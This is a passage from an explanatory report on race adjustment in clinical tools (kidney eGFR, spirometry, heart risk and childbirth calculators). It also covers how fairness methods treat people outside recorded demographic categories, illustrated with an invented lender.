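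Khazanchi and colleagues studied the results among 181,314 candidates, 31% of them Black. According to HealthDay (2026), 21,119 people received corrections between January 2023 and June 2025, gaining a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of these people received a kidney during the study. Some would have received one anyway, so this number overstates the policy's effect.

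A better measure is the change in the transplant rate when the policy began. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings each month, but the decline was equally fast among other candidates, so it does not mean that Black candidates were losing what they had gained. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella says the rate levelled off because the policy gave back lost waiting time only once, so it could not keep raising the rate.

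The transplant rate for other patients rose by 0.6 per 1,000 listings, which was not statistically significant. Several physicians wrote in an editorial that this disproves "zero-sum concerns", according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026). That conclusion is too strong, because if the number of kidneys had stayed the same, the gain for Black candidates would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for other patients. Khazanchi cautions that more kidneys became available in those years, which may have hidden such a loss. A correction can be fair even if it moves some people down the list, since they had been ahead partly because of an error.

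Fewer than a third of Black candidates received a correction. Some had never been delayed, because they learned of their kidney disease only when they needed dialysis. Others could not prove the delay. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, followed 274 Black candidates at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago whom the national network had identified as possibly eligible:

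| What happened | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Received waiting time | 109 |
| Hospital had no qualifying laboratory records | 104 |
| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| No longer on the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

The 109 patients gained between one month and 21 years of waiting time each, and 27 of them had received a kidney by July 2024. The 104 without records may include many who lost as much time, because patients often have blood tests at clinics and emergency departments that do not share results with the transplant hospital. The policy currently helps patients who had regular medical care the most. Obayemi and colleagues suggest that hospitals employ people to help patients find old test results.

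At least ten patients have sued the United Network for Organ Sharing since 2023, according to Word In Black (2026), and in September 2025 a federal judge allowed a case to proceed.

The switch affected transplants, but it hardly changed referrals to specialists in the Stanford study of more than 547,000 adults. Its lead author, Marika Cusick, points out in Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* that doctors do not base their decisions on eGFR alone. A doctor considering a referral can weigh an estimate of 31 against everything else in the patient's file. The rules for waiting time do not allow this kind of judgment, so a small change in the estimate can matter a great deal.

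### Drug doses and clinical trials

A lower eGFR helps a patient qualify for the transplant list, but it can also rule out a medicine. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so doctors reduce the dose or avoid the drug when kidney function is poor. American labelling rules out metformin, a common diabetes drug, for patients with an eGFR below 30.

Two more 59-year-old men show how the change can affect treatment. The first is Black and has a creatinine level of 2.5. His eGFR falls from 31.4 under the 2009 equation to 28.9 under the 2021 one, so he can no longer take metformin. The second is white and has a creatinine level of 2.4. His eGFR rises from 28.5 to 30.3, so he can now take it. A clinical trial that required an eGFR of at least 30 would have accepted only the first man before the change and would accept only the second after it. Whether the change helps either man depends on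 his true GFR. If the first man's is 32, he loses a useful drug for no reason, and if the second man's is 28, he may take one that is unsafe for him.

Many pharmacists don't use these equations for dosing at all. They still rely on Cockcroft-Gault, which estimates how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

$$\frac{(140-\text{age}) \times \text{weight in kg}}{72 \times S} \times 0.85\ [\text{if female}].$$

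On 1 June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and five pharmacy organisations called for a national switch from Cockcroft-Gault to the 2021 equation for medication decisions. The call followed a consensus paper that Healio's *National Kidney Foundation consensus* (2025) reported. Cockcroft-Gault has no race term, so the case for replacing it rests mainly on accuracy. Cockcroft and Gault developed the equation with older creatinine tests and a small group of men, and clinics disagree about which body weight to enter.

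The new guidance includes a correction for body size. Standard eGFR is scaled to a body surface area of 1.73 square metres, but the right dose depends on how much a patient's own kidneys clear, so the pharmacist multiplies the eGFR by the patient's surface area and divides by 1.73. If the man with a creatinine level of 3.5 weighs 80 kilograms and has a surface area of 1.95 square metres, this gives about 22 millilitres per minute, while Cockcroft-Gault gives about 26. If a drug required a lower dose below 25 millilitres per minute, the choice of equation would change his prescription.

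Neither equation is well tested in people with cancer, whose chemotherapy doses often depend on kidney function. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* notes that the studies behind the CKD-EPI equations typically excluded these patients.

### Uneven adoption

The US Department of Veterans Affairs planned to move all its laboratories to the race-free equation by April 2022, and most reported doing so, according to the AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care*. Elsewhere the change has been slower. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports a discussion among clinicians from three health systems. At MultiCare in Washington State, the proposal went through a diversity committee, the laboratories, several medical departments and several executive committees. Pharmacy leaders there resisted it at first because they were concerned about dosing.

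At Cook County Health in Chicago, where most patients are Black or Latino, nobody opposed the change, but doctors had difficult conversations with people who suddenly learned they had chronic kidney disease. Between 20% and 30% of patients there pay for their own care, which makes it harder to add a cystatin C test. Some clinics also have bedside analysers that are hard to update from the older equations. Two of the clinicians recommend that such clinics send a blood sample to a full laboratory at least once a year.

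*CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes, reports that the European Federation of Clinical Chemistry and Laboratory Medicine still supports the 2009 equation, without the multiplier for Black patients, and recommends more use of cystatin C. Using the 2009 equation this way avoids the overestimate that the 2021 equation introduced for the non-Black majority, but it gives Black Europeans lower estimates than either the 2021 equation or the 2009 equation with the multiplier.

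It is less clear than in the United States whether those estimates are too low. A Dutch study, *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification*, compared the equations in a multi-ethnic population. With the 2009 multiplier, participants of Ghanaian and African Surinamese origin had an average eGFR 3 to 5 units higher than participants without African ancestry. Without a race adjustment, their average was about 9 to 10 units lower. These comparisons cannot show which equation is more accurate for Black people in the Netherlands, because that requires direct measurements of GFR.

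## What do lung, heart and childbirth scores show about race adjustment?

The kidney equations used race to help estimate something that laboratories had not measured directly. A lung test measures the patient's breath directly, and doctors have then used race to decide whether the result is normal. Calculators for heart disease and childbirth have used race to predict what will happen to a patient. Evidence about race in one of these scores is therefore a poor guide to its role in the others.

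### A different normal for each group

Spirometry is the most common lung function test. The patient takes a deep breath and blows into a machine as hard and as long as possible. The machine records how much air comes out in the first second (the forced expiratory volume, or FEV1) and in the whole breath (the forced vital capacity, or FVC). A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC suggests narrowed airways, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). If the ratio is normal but the volumes are low, the lungs may be unable to fill properly, though low volumes can have other causes.

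Taller people have bigger lungs, and lung function declines with age, so two litres may be healthy for one person and a sign of disease in another. Doctors therefore use a reference equation, which predicts the value for a healthy non-smoker of the same age, sex and height, and often the same race. They report the result as

$$\text{percent predicted} = 100 \times \frac{\text{measured value}}{\text{predicted value}}.$$

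One common rule treats 80% or more as normal. Another uses the lower limit of normal, the value that 95% of healthy people in the reference population exceed.

*Race in pulmonary function test interpretation* (Bhakta, 2023) gives the example of a 47-year-old woman who is 165 centimetres tall and has an FEV1 of 2.0 litres.

| | Equation for Black patients | Equation for white patients |
|---|---|---|
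| Predicted FEV1 | 2.53 litres | 2.94 litres |
| Percent predicted | 79% | 68% |
| Lower limit of normal | 1.93 litres | 2.31 litres |
| Result by the lower limit | Normal | Abnormal |

A breath that counts as normal if the clinic records the patient as Black may lead to more tests if it records her as white. The two equations work like group-specific thresholds on the amount of air, with a lower threshold for Black patients. A lower threshold helps someone applying for a loan, but in a lung test it can delay a diagnosis.

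Both equations come from the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), which published them in 2012. Lovinsky-Desir, in *ATS Statement on the Use of Race and Ethnicity*, reports that the data covered 74,187 healthy non-smokers, of whom 57,395 were white and 3,545 were Black. Many laboratories had used a cruder method. They cut the predicted lung volumes of patients of African or Asian ancestry by 10% to 15%, as Hughes (2024) recalls in *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports*. Hughes had suggested in an earlier book that laboratories note a patient's ethnic origin on the report without adjusting the numbers.

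In 2022 the Initiative introduced GLI Global, a single equation for all patients based on a weighted average of the same data. Bhakta explains that it usually predicts higher values than the old equation for Black patients and lower values than the one for white patients. Doctors call it "race-neutral" because they no longer need a patient's race to use it. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* notes that the equation is still a composite of race-specific ones, so its results depend on how much weight each group received.

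Lovinsky-Desir lists patients whose care could depend on the choice of equation. The last column uses an older average equation, which predicts nearly the same values as GLI Global.

| Patient | Decision | Black equation | White equation | Average equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 54, FEV1 1.44 litres | Life insurance | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Man, 54, FVC 3.90 litres | Tests for disease of the lung tissue | 81% | 68% | 74% |
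| Man, 60, FVC 2.2 litres | Breathing support for muscle weakness | 57% | 49% | 53% |
| Man, 60, FVC 1.6 litres | Assessment for a lung transplant | 42% | 35% | 38% |
| Man, 60, FEV1 1.1 litres | Surgery for lung cancer | 31% | 26% | 28% |

With a cutoff of 80%, the man in the second row has normal lungs by the Black equation and abnormal lungs by the average one. If he is Black, switching to the average equation may lead to an earlier diagnosis. For the man with cancer, a lower figure may lead surgeons to consider him too frail for the operation. With a cutoff of 50% for breathing support, the man in the third row would qualify under the white equation but not under the average one.

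### Is the lower average healthy?

The predicted FEV1 for the 47-year-old woman is 14% lower if she is Black. Everyone agrees that healthy Black people in the GLI data had lower readings on average, but people disagree about whether that difference is harmless.

Physiologists once attributed the racial difference in lung function to the length of people's limbs relative to their chests. Bhakta replies that this explains too little of the difference, and that body proportions partly reflect the environment. Premature birth, childhood infections, poor nutrition, smoke and polluted air can all reduce lung function. People with mild, undiagnosed damage may be counted as healthy in the reference data. If such damage is more common among Black people, a race-specific equation treats it as normal for them.

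*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* (2025) defends the race-specific approach. Its statistical models fitted people's data less well without race, so it concludes that using a white equation for Black patients could overdiagnose about 30% of them. It also estimates that race-neutral equations miss 30% of restricted lungs in white people. Both figures assume that the race-specific result is correct. The better fit shows that race helps predict lung volume, but a low volume could be harmful even if it is common in a group.

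A fairer test is whether race-specific results better identify people who are ill or will become ill. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found no such advantage for breathlessness or for damage visible on chest scans. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* summarises other research in which low lung function had similar implications for survival regardless of race. In data on 369,077 people in the United States and Britain, the 2012 equations and GLI Global ranked people's risk of symptoms, hospital admission, new lung disease and death about equally well. The area under the ROC curve never differed by more than 0.011.

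These results weaken the case for race-specific equations, but they don't establish that GLI Global puts the lower limit of normal in the right place. Switching equations shifts a whole group's results up or down but hardly changes the ranking within the group, so a measure of ranking is not very sensitive to the switch. At the lower limit of normal, GLI Global identified more of the Black people who had or later developed a health problem, but also flagged more of those who did not. The reverse happened for white and Hispanic people. Whether missed cases or false alarms are worse depends on the decision, and Bhakta notes that most of the thresholds in use have little evidence to support them.

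### Who changes category?

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* examined 8,431 Black and white people who had taken lung tests. Using the race-neutral equation raised the share of Black people classified as having restricted lungs from 26.8% to 37.5% and lowered the share of white people from 22.6% to 18.0%.

Projections from a national health survey suggest that switching completely from the 2012 equations to GLI Global could change whether 12.5 million Americans are recorded as having a breathing impairment. It would also change official ratings of medical impairment for 8.2 million adults exposed to dust or fumes at work. The table shows the net changes for Black and white people.

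| Outcome | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without obstruction | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe COPD | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe impairment rating | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Lungs too weak for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly disability pay for veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

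Far fewer people would notice a difference than the table counts, because most of those in the firefighting row have no plans to fight fires, and doctors do not diagnose disease from spirometry alone. The financial effects are easier to trace. About 216,000 Black veterans could receive more money. Most of them would gain between $1,991 and $4,110 a year, and a few would gain $27,600. About 150,000 white veterans would lose $1,991 or $4,110 a year.

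Switching to a race-neutral equation for lung function can both help and harm the same person. A Black firefighter whose result now falls below the limit may become eligible for compensation but lose the job. Bonner and colleagues found in 2023 that surgeons were less likely to recommend removing a lung tumour from a Black patient when they read the results with a race-neutral equation. Some of those patients would miss an operation that might have cured them, while others would avoid complications whose risk surgeons had underestimated with the old equation.

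The effect on lung transplants would have been small. On the 2020 waiting list, using GLI Global would have moved Black and Asian candidates up 21 places on average but shortened their expected wait by only about four days. Since 2021 the rules for ranking candidates have not used spirometry, although it can still affect who gets onto the list.

### Heart risk with and without race

The pooled cohort equations of 2013 estimate a person's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and doctors use the estimate to decide whether to offer a statin. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, LaShyra Nolen, a hospital doctor in Boston, describes how the question "Black, White, or other?" would appear in the calculator at the end of a visit, and Nolen had to ask the patient or guess.

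One example is a 60-year-old woman who does not smoke or have diabetes. Her total cholesterol is 213 and her HDL ("good") cholesterol is 50, both in milligrams per decilitre, and her untreated systolic blood pressure is 145. The 2013 equations estimate her risk at 8.2% if she is Black and 4.7% if she is white, so she would reach a 7.5% threshold for a statin only if she is Black. The size of the gap depends on the patient's other characteristics. For a 58-year-old man with the same cholesterol and a blood pressure of 120, the estimate is about 7% for either race.

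In heart risk scores, the race adjustment often leads to more treatment for Black patients, whereas in lung testing it could hide their disease. KFF, a health policy research organisation, warns in *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* that the heart adjustment may lead doctors to prescribe statins disproportionately to Black people. That is a problem only if the higher risk estimates are wrong. If they are right, a calculator that ignores race could deprive some Black patients of a useful drug.

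In 2023, the American Heart Association introduced a replacement called PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events). *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* reports that its developers used data from 1992 to 2022 on 3.2 million adults, of whom 13% were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian. The older equations used studies that enrolled people between 1968 and 1990. PREVENT does not take race as an input, but it adds kidney function and can include a measure of deprivation in the patient's ZIP code. The ZIP code may provide some of the information that race did.

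*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared the two calculators in 298,276 patients aged 40 to 79. The calculators ranked patients about equally well in every racial and ethnic group. The researchers also measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when observed risk rises in step with predicted risk. For the 2013 equations, the slope was significantly below 1 in every group, which the researchers interpret as substantial overestimation of risk. For PREVENT, it was close to 1 in every group, including the separate Asian and Hispanic subgroups.

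PREVENT shows that a score can be well calibrated across groups without using race. Its developers also changed the data and the other inputs, so comparing it with the old equations does not show that removing race caused the improvement. The old equations were wrong for white patients too, so race cannot be the main reason for the error. Newer data probably explain much of the gain, since heart attacks have become less common and treatment has improved.

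Lower risk estimates mean fewer statin prescriptions unless the treatment threshold also falls. In March 2026 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association replaced their 2018 cholesterol guideline with one that uses PREVENT to guide treatment (American Heart Association, *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, 2026). The guideline uses PREVENT for adults aged 30 to 79 without known heart disease whose LDL ("bad") cholesterol is between 70 and 189 (American College of Cardiology, *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol*, 2026). Doctors now begin to consider treatment at a ten-year risk of 3%, which epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) describes as roughly equivalent to 7.5% under the old equations.

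The lower threshold should prevent most of the drop in eligibility that PREVENT would otherwise have caused, and it may make some people newly eligible. According to reports of the guideline, the old estimates were 40% to 50% too high. If so, an old score of 7.5% corresponds to a real risk of about 5%, well above the new 3% threshold. But for patients between 3% and 5%, doctors are supposed to look for other warning signs, such as a family history of early heart disease, before prescribing.

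For statins, the choice of threshold probably matters more than whether race is removed from the score. Coots and colleagues estimated that including race changes the decision for only about 2% of patients, whereas lowering the threshold can change it for anyone whose risk is near the threshold.

A score that is well calibrated by race can still be inaccurate for other groups. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* found that PREVENT gives people with HIV lower risk estimates than the 2013 equations do. Earlier research suggests the 2013 estimates were already too low for people with HIV, especially women and Black people. The study had no records of later heart attacks or strokes, so it could not measure PREVENT's error directly.

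### The childbirth calculator

A woman who has had a caesarean can usually plan another one or attempt a vaginal birth. The attempt avoids surgery if it succeeds, but if it fails she needs an unplanned caesarean, which is riskier than a planned one. In 2007 a research network called the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units published a calculator for her chance of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w}},$$

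$$\begin{aligned} w = {} & 3.766 - 0.039 \times \text{age} - 0.060 \times \text{BMI} \\ & - 0.671\ [\text{if Black}] - 0.680\ [\text{if Hispanic}] \\ & + 0.888\ [\text{if any earlier vaginal birth}] \\ & + 1.003\ [\text{if a vaginal birth since the caesarean}] \\ & - 0.632\ [\text{if the reason for the caesarean may recur}]. \end{aligned}$$

BMI (body mass index) measures weight relative to height. The terms for Black and Hispanic women each roughly halve the predicted odds of success and cancel most of the benefit of an earlier vaginal birth. *A patient-led approach to vaginal birth after c-section*, from the Bixby Center, a reproductive health research centre in San Francisco, reports that Black and Latina patients typically received scores 5 to 15 percentage points lower than white patients.

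A 28-year-old white woman with a BMI of 28, no earlier vaginal births and a caesarean for a reason unlikely to recur has a score of 73%. An otherwise identical Black or Hispanic woman has a score of 58%. *Automating Racism* explains that, among women with scores below 60%, research had found twice the rate of complications in those who attempted a vaginal birth as in those who scheduled a caesarean. A doctor could reasonably use 60% as a cutoff, and would then encourage the white woman to attempt a vaginal birth and advise the Black or Hispanic woman against it.

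If the score only informs a patient's own choice, she benefits from accuracy, but if a doctor or hospital uses it to decide who may try a vaginal birth, a low score takes the choice away from her. The outcome also depends on staff, who decide when to stop labour and operate. If they gave up sooner with Black women, the old data would show a lower success rate for them, and the calculator would give the next Black woman a lower score, which could then be used as a reason not to let her try.

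The research network replaced the calculator in 2021 with one that does not use race. When researchers tried both on 225 patients, the area under the ROC curve was 0.74 for the new version and 0.71 for the old. Among the 83 Black and Hispanic patients, the average predicted chance of success was 60% with the old calculator and 69% with the new one, while 76% had a vaginal birth. With so few patients, the underlying success rate could plausibly be between about 67% and 85%. The old calculator therefore seems to underestimate this group's chances, but these data can't establish whether the new one does too.

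National figures are less favourable. *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) reports that after the revision 77.2% of white women's attempts succeeded, compared with 75.0% for Hispanic, 71.0% for Asian and 67.0% for Black women. A calculator without race will tend to overestimate Black women's chances unless differences in age, weight and medical history account for the ten-point gap between white and Black women.

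Hikade and colleagues also found that neither the rate of attempts nor the rate of vaginal births changed after the revision, overall or in any of the four groups. These figures provide no evidence that removing race from the calculator let more women avoid surgery, though including it could have steered women towards surgery. Some hospitals may have kept the old version, and others may never have relied much on the score. A woman's own wishes, and whether her local hospital allows attempts, may matter more than the score.

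Any steering that occurred may have been especially harmful to Black and Latina women. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that they had severe complications more often after planned caesareans than after successful vaginal births, while white women had similar rates after both. But this comparison makes attempting a vaginal birth look safer than it is, because it leaves out failed attempts. Black women who had unplanned caesareans had the highest estimated risk of any group in the study. A woman deciding how to give birth cannot know whether an attempt at vaginal birth will succeed, so she needs the average risk across all attempts.

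### How far had practice moved by late 2026?

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026) described a growing number of medical specialties and institutions that had moved away from race-based tools. The leading American calculators for heart risk, cholesterol and childbirth no longer use race as an input. The American Thoracic Society, a professional body for lung specialists, recommended GLI Global for lung testing in *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (2023), which also warned that the effects were uncertain and could include harm. The American Medical Association has since changed its guides for rating permanent impairment, according to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments*.

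Hospitals have followed at different speeds. *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, from AONL, an organisation of nurse leaders, reports that twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to drop race from four tools. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) lists these as the kidney equation, the lung test, the childbirth calculator and guidelines for anaemia in pregnancy. CERCA, a similar coalition in New York City, had removed race from only one of its three priority tools across seven health systems by 2023.

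The best recent evidence on lung laboratories comes from an early 2024 survey of specialists, reported in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation* (Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026). Of those who answered, 54% said their laboratory used a race-neutral equation, 30% said it used a race-specific one, and 16% did not know. Only about half correctly answered two questions about how each type of equation would affect a Black and a white patient with otherwise identical details. The survey had 66 respondents, nearly all at academic hospitals, which may have changed equations sooner than other hospitals.

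Nolen writes that treatment guidelines for heart failure also still use race, and that some doctors still choose blood pressure drugs by race although the guideline changed in 2025. CHCF, a health foundation in California, says progress is slow partly because doctors, software vendors, specialist societies and insurers each control part of the process, so none of them can remove a tool from use everywhere.

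Only 9% of the lung specialists surveyed wanted to keep race-specific equations alone, whereas most clinicians in a 2021 survey had preferred them. More saw disadvantages in the change, with 25% naming misclassification of disease and 13% a loss of precision. One feared that healthy patients would receive abnormal results, and another that patients would lose diagnoses on which their care or insurance payments depended. Outside lung medicine, Manski and colleagues argue that doctors should use any information that improves a prediction.

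DiMe, a digital medicine society that advises hospitals on removing race, answers such concerns by recommending that hospitals replace broad racial categories with more specific clinical and social information. This is easier for heart risk, where PREVENT already offers a tested alternative, than for lungs. The specialists in the survey liked the idea of a new lung equation with inputs such as sitting height about as much as they liked GLI Global, but no such equation is ready for routine use yet.

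The Department of Veterans Affairs is the most important holdout against race-neutral lung testing. Brems and colleagues report that about 30% of its laboratories had switched before it paused the transition. Until the transition resumes, a veteran with weak lungs may get a different disability rating depending on which laboratory does the test.

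## How should people outside the recorded categories be treated?

A laboratory that uses race-specific lung equations has to choose one for every patient, including a patient with a Black father and a Chinese mother. The hypothetical lender has a similar problem when an applicant belongs to neither group A nor group B. The residual category consists of people outside a classification's main groups, such as multiracial people, non-binary people and those labelled "other".

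### Whom do the categories leave out?

Labelling Americans as Black or White left out 11% of the population in 2023, according to Wang, while labelling them as men or women left out 1% to 2%. Dividing people into disabled and non-disabled leaves out nobody, because the second group includes everyone without a disability.

Some people are outside the categories only because researchers did not bother to include them. Asian Americans, for example, are numerous enough that a lender could add a row for them to its table. Multiracial people are harder to place because they share characteristics with several groups and also have some of their own. Non-binary people define themselves as different from men and women, so putting them in whichever of those groups they resemble contradicts the label. In the 2000 census, 97% of the people who ticked "Some other race" also gave their origin as Hispanic,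 so most of them belonged to a recognised group that the race question did not offer.

These differences affect how an auditor should count people. Wang thinks counting a multiracial person in two racial groups can be informative, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. People from several small groups sometimes prefer a joint label, such as "gender minority", because it helps them form alliances. A joint label may help detect a shared disadvantage, but a lender that gave everyone under it the same estimate would assume that they repay at similar rates. Disability is an extreme case, since two disabled people may have little in common except how others treat them.

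Auditors also leave out some groups for being small. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools but lets auditors exclude any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 2.9% of the US population and 22% of Alaska's, so whether an audit covers them may depend on where the applicants live. Wang suggests interviewing people when a group is too small for reliable statistics.

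Laboratory tests of fairness methods are often designed so that every example belongs to a recorded group. In the image experiment described earlier, every picture was either in colour or in greyscale, so the results cannot show how a method would treat a person outside the recorded categories.

### How governments made the categories

The first American census, in 1790, counted free white males in two age bands, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) describes how the categories later changed. Census officials used "mulatto" for people of mixed Black and white descent in the 1870s and 1880s, added "quadroon" in 1890, and kept only "Negro" in 1900. They brought "mulatto" back in 1910 and 1920, then dropped it permanently in 1930 and counted anyone with known African ancestry as "Negro". The same woman could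 have been counted as "mulatto" in 1920 and "Negro" in 1930.

Courts changed the boundaries too. Immigrants could become citizens only if they were white or, after the Civil War, of African descent. In 1922 the US Supreme Court refused citizenship to Takao Ozawa, who was born in Japan, because he was not "Caucasian". A year later it refused citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in India, ruling that he was Caucasian but not white.

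Interviewers decided a person's race until the 1960 census, when people began to describe themselves. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, explain that a 1977 federal directive set out five groups: American Indians and Alaska Natives, Asians and Pacific Islanders, non-Hispanic Blacks, non-Hispanic whites, and Hispanics. Companies and schools adopted the same list. A 1997 revision separated Pacific Islanders from Asians, made Hispanic an ethnicity instead of a race, and let people choose more than one race. Parents in interracial marriages had campaigned for the option to choose more than one, and the census adopted it in 2000. A lender or hospital with older files may therefore have no record of who was multiracial.

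Local records don't always follow the federal list. The Broward County data used in the COMPAS dispute list Hispanic as a race, have no category for Pacific Islanders, and label 343 cases "Other". Jeff Larson, one of the ProPublica journalists who analysed the data, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had decided each defendant's race.

Even a person with a clear sense of identity can have several racial labels. Someone may identify as both Black and white, tick only "Black" on a form, and look white to a loan officer. Hanna and colleagues argue that researchers should choose the label that matches what they are studying. To test whether loan officers discriminate, researchers need the race that the officers see. The race people tick on a form may be more suitable for studying rates of disease. The group a multiracial person is "closest" to therefore depends on the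 purpose of the comparison.

Wang notes that people tend to understand gender as an inner identity and race as a matter of ancestry. A person's gender can change during their lifetime, so an organisation that relies on gender labels may need to ask again from time to time. Age changes too, but the organisation can calculate it from a date of birth.

### Should an algorithm draw the categories?

Benthall and Haynes think a system that ignores race will reproduce racial inequality, but that using racial labels reinforces categories governments created to treat people unequally. They propose that an algorithm should instead look for the groups that segregation has produced, without using racial labels.

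Their method starts with facts that influence how people assign race, such as skin colour, social class and national origin. It averages these facts for each neighbourhood and then uses principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the combination of features that varies most. Consider an invented town with four neighbourhoods:

| Neighbourhood | Dark skin | Low income | Foreign-born parents |
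|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| 2 | 75% | 65% | 15% |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 15% | 20% | 15% |

Skin colour and income differ sharply between neighbourhoods and rise and fall together, while the share with foreign-born parents hardly varies. The combination that varies most is approximately

$$0.8 \times [\text{dark skin}] + 0.6 \times [\text{low income}],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the description fits the person and 0 if it does not. A cutoff then divides people into two groups, which a lender could use in place of A and B. A multiracial resident gets a place in one of the groups without having to choose a box, and the groups can change as the town does.

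The result depends heavily on the cutoff, though, which somebody still has to choose. A poor resident with light skin scores 0.6, which puts them with their richer light-skinned neighbours if the cutoff is 0.7 and with the dark-skinned residents if it is 0.5. The method also requires sensitive information, perhaps including photographs for judging skin colour.

Hanna and colleagues agree that fairness researchers have paid too little attention to where racial labels come from, but they reject this solution. People sort one another by race, with real consequences, and a lender that measured only "race-like" groups could miss those consequences. Groups derived from housing segregation may also be a poor guide to discrimination in courts, schools or workplaces. And people would probably interpret the new groups as races, as many customers of DNA-testing companies do with their ancestry results,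 despite warnings from geneticists.

Neither side has tested its view on this point, because Benthall and Haynes did not build the system. They suggest comparing the groups it infers with the races people report. But they would count a poor match as either a possible failure or a possible discovery of unrecognised discrimination, so the comparison alone could not show whether the method works. A lender could reduce the risk by using inferred groups to look for new problems while still checking its results by reported race.

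### A third group at the invented lender

Most organisations will keep their existing categories and need a rule for people outside them. Suppose a middle scorer from a third group, C, applies to the invented lender. The lender has records of only 20 members of C, all middle scorers, and 11 of them repaid. It breaks even when 44% of borrowers repay.

| How the lender treats C | Estimated chance of repayment | Decision |
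|---|---|---|
| As a separate group | 55% (11 of 20) | Loan |
| As part of A | 50% (161 of 320) | Loan |
| As part of B | 41% (131 of 320) | Refusal |
| Leaves C out of training | 50%, 40% or no estimate | Depends on the software |
| Averages the estimates for A and B | 45% | Loan |
| Uses the generic model | 45% (281 of 620) | Loan |
| Uses overlapping groups | 45% or 55% | Loan |
| Lets the applicant choose | 45% without the label, 55% with it | Loan |

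A separate estimate uses the most relevant records, but there are only 20 of them. With 11 repayments, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 74%. If C's true rate were 40%, the same as B's, the lender would have a 13% chance of seeing at least 11 repayments. Three more defaults would have lowered the estimate to 40%, and the lender would have refused the loan. The lender would need records of roughly 380 past middle scorers from C to estimate the rate to within about 5 percentage points.

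If the lender leaves C out of training, the applicant's estimate depends on how the formula represents A and B, which the lender may never have thought about. A common way is to add one term for membership of B. Anyone outside B then gets the estimate for A, so the applicant from C gets 50%. If the developer had added a term for A instead, the same applicant would get 40%. Some programs produce no estimate for a label that was not in the training data.

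The average of A and B equals the generic model's estimate here because the two groups have the same number of middle scorers. If A had 900 and B had 300, with the same repayment rates, the average would still be 45% because it weights the two groups equally, but the generic model would estimate about 48% because it gives larger groups more weight. Neither estimate uses much information about C.

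Statisticians often prefer a compromise that gives a small group's own records more weight as they accumulate. If $n$ is the number of records for C and $k$ is a number that controls how cautious the estimate is, the lender could use

$$\frac{n \times 55\% + k \times 45\%}{n + k}.$$

The repayment rates in A and B are each 5 points away from the overall rate of 45%. If groups typically differ by that much, a suitable $k$ is about 100, and the estimate for C is 46.7%. If C had 500 records and the same repayment rate, the estimate would be 53.3%. The method is a reasonable way to use C's 20 records without relying on them too heavily, although $k$ is a rough guess based on only two groups.

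With group-specific thresholds, the applicant's chance of a loan also depends on which group's threshold the lender applies. Under the earlier rule that approves 60% of the repayers in each group, the lender refuses A's middle scorers and approves a random 75% of B's. The applicant therefore gets no loan if the lender treats them as a member of A, and has a 75% chance if it treats them as a member of B. A separate threshold for C would give them a 60% chance. Being treated as a member of A hurts this applicant when the label sets the threshold, even though it helps them when the lender puts the label into the score.

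### Experiments with census data

Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested three of these options on people whose recorded race was "Other". They used 2018 census survey data from California to train an ordinary neural network and five fairness methods. They either kept "Other" as a separate group, gave each person in it the race of the most similar person outside it, or left the whole group out of training.

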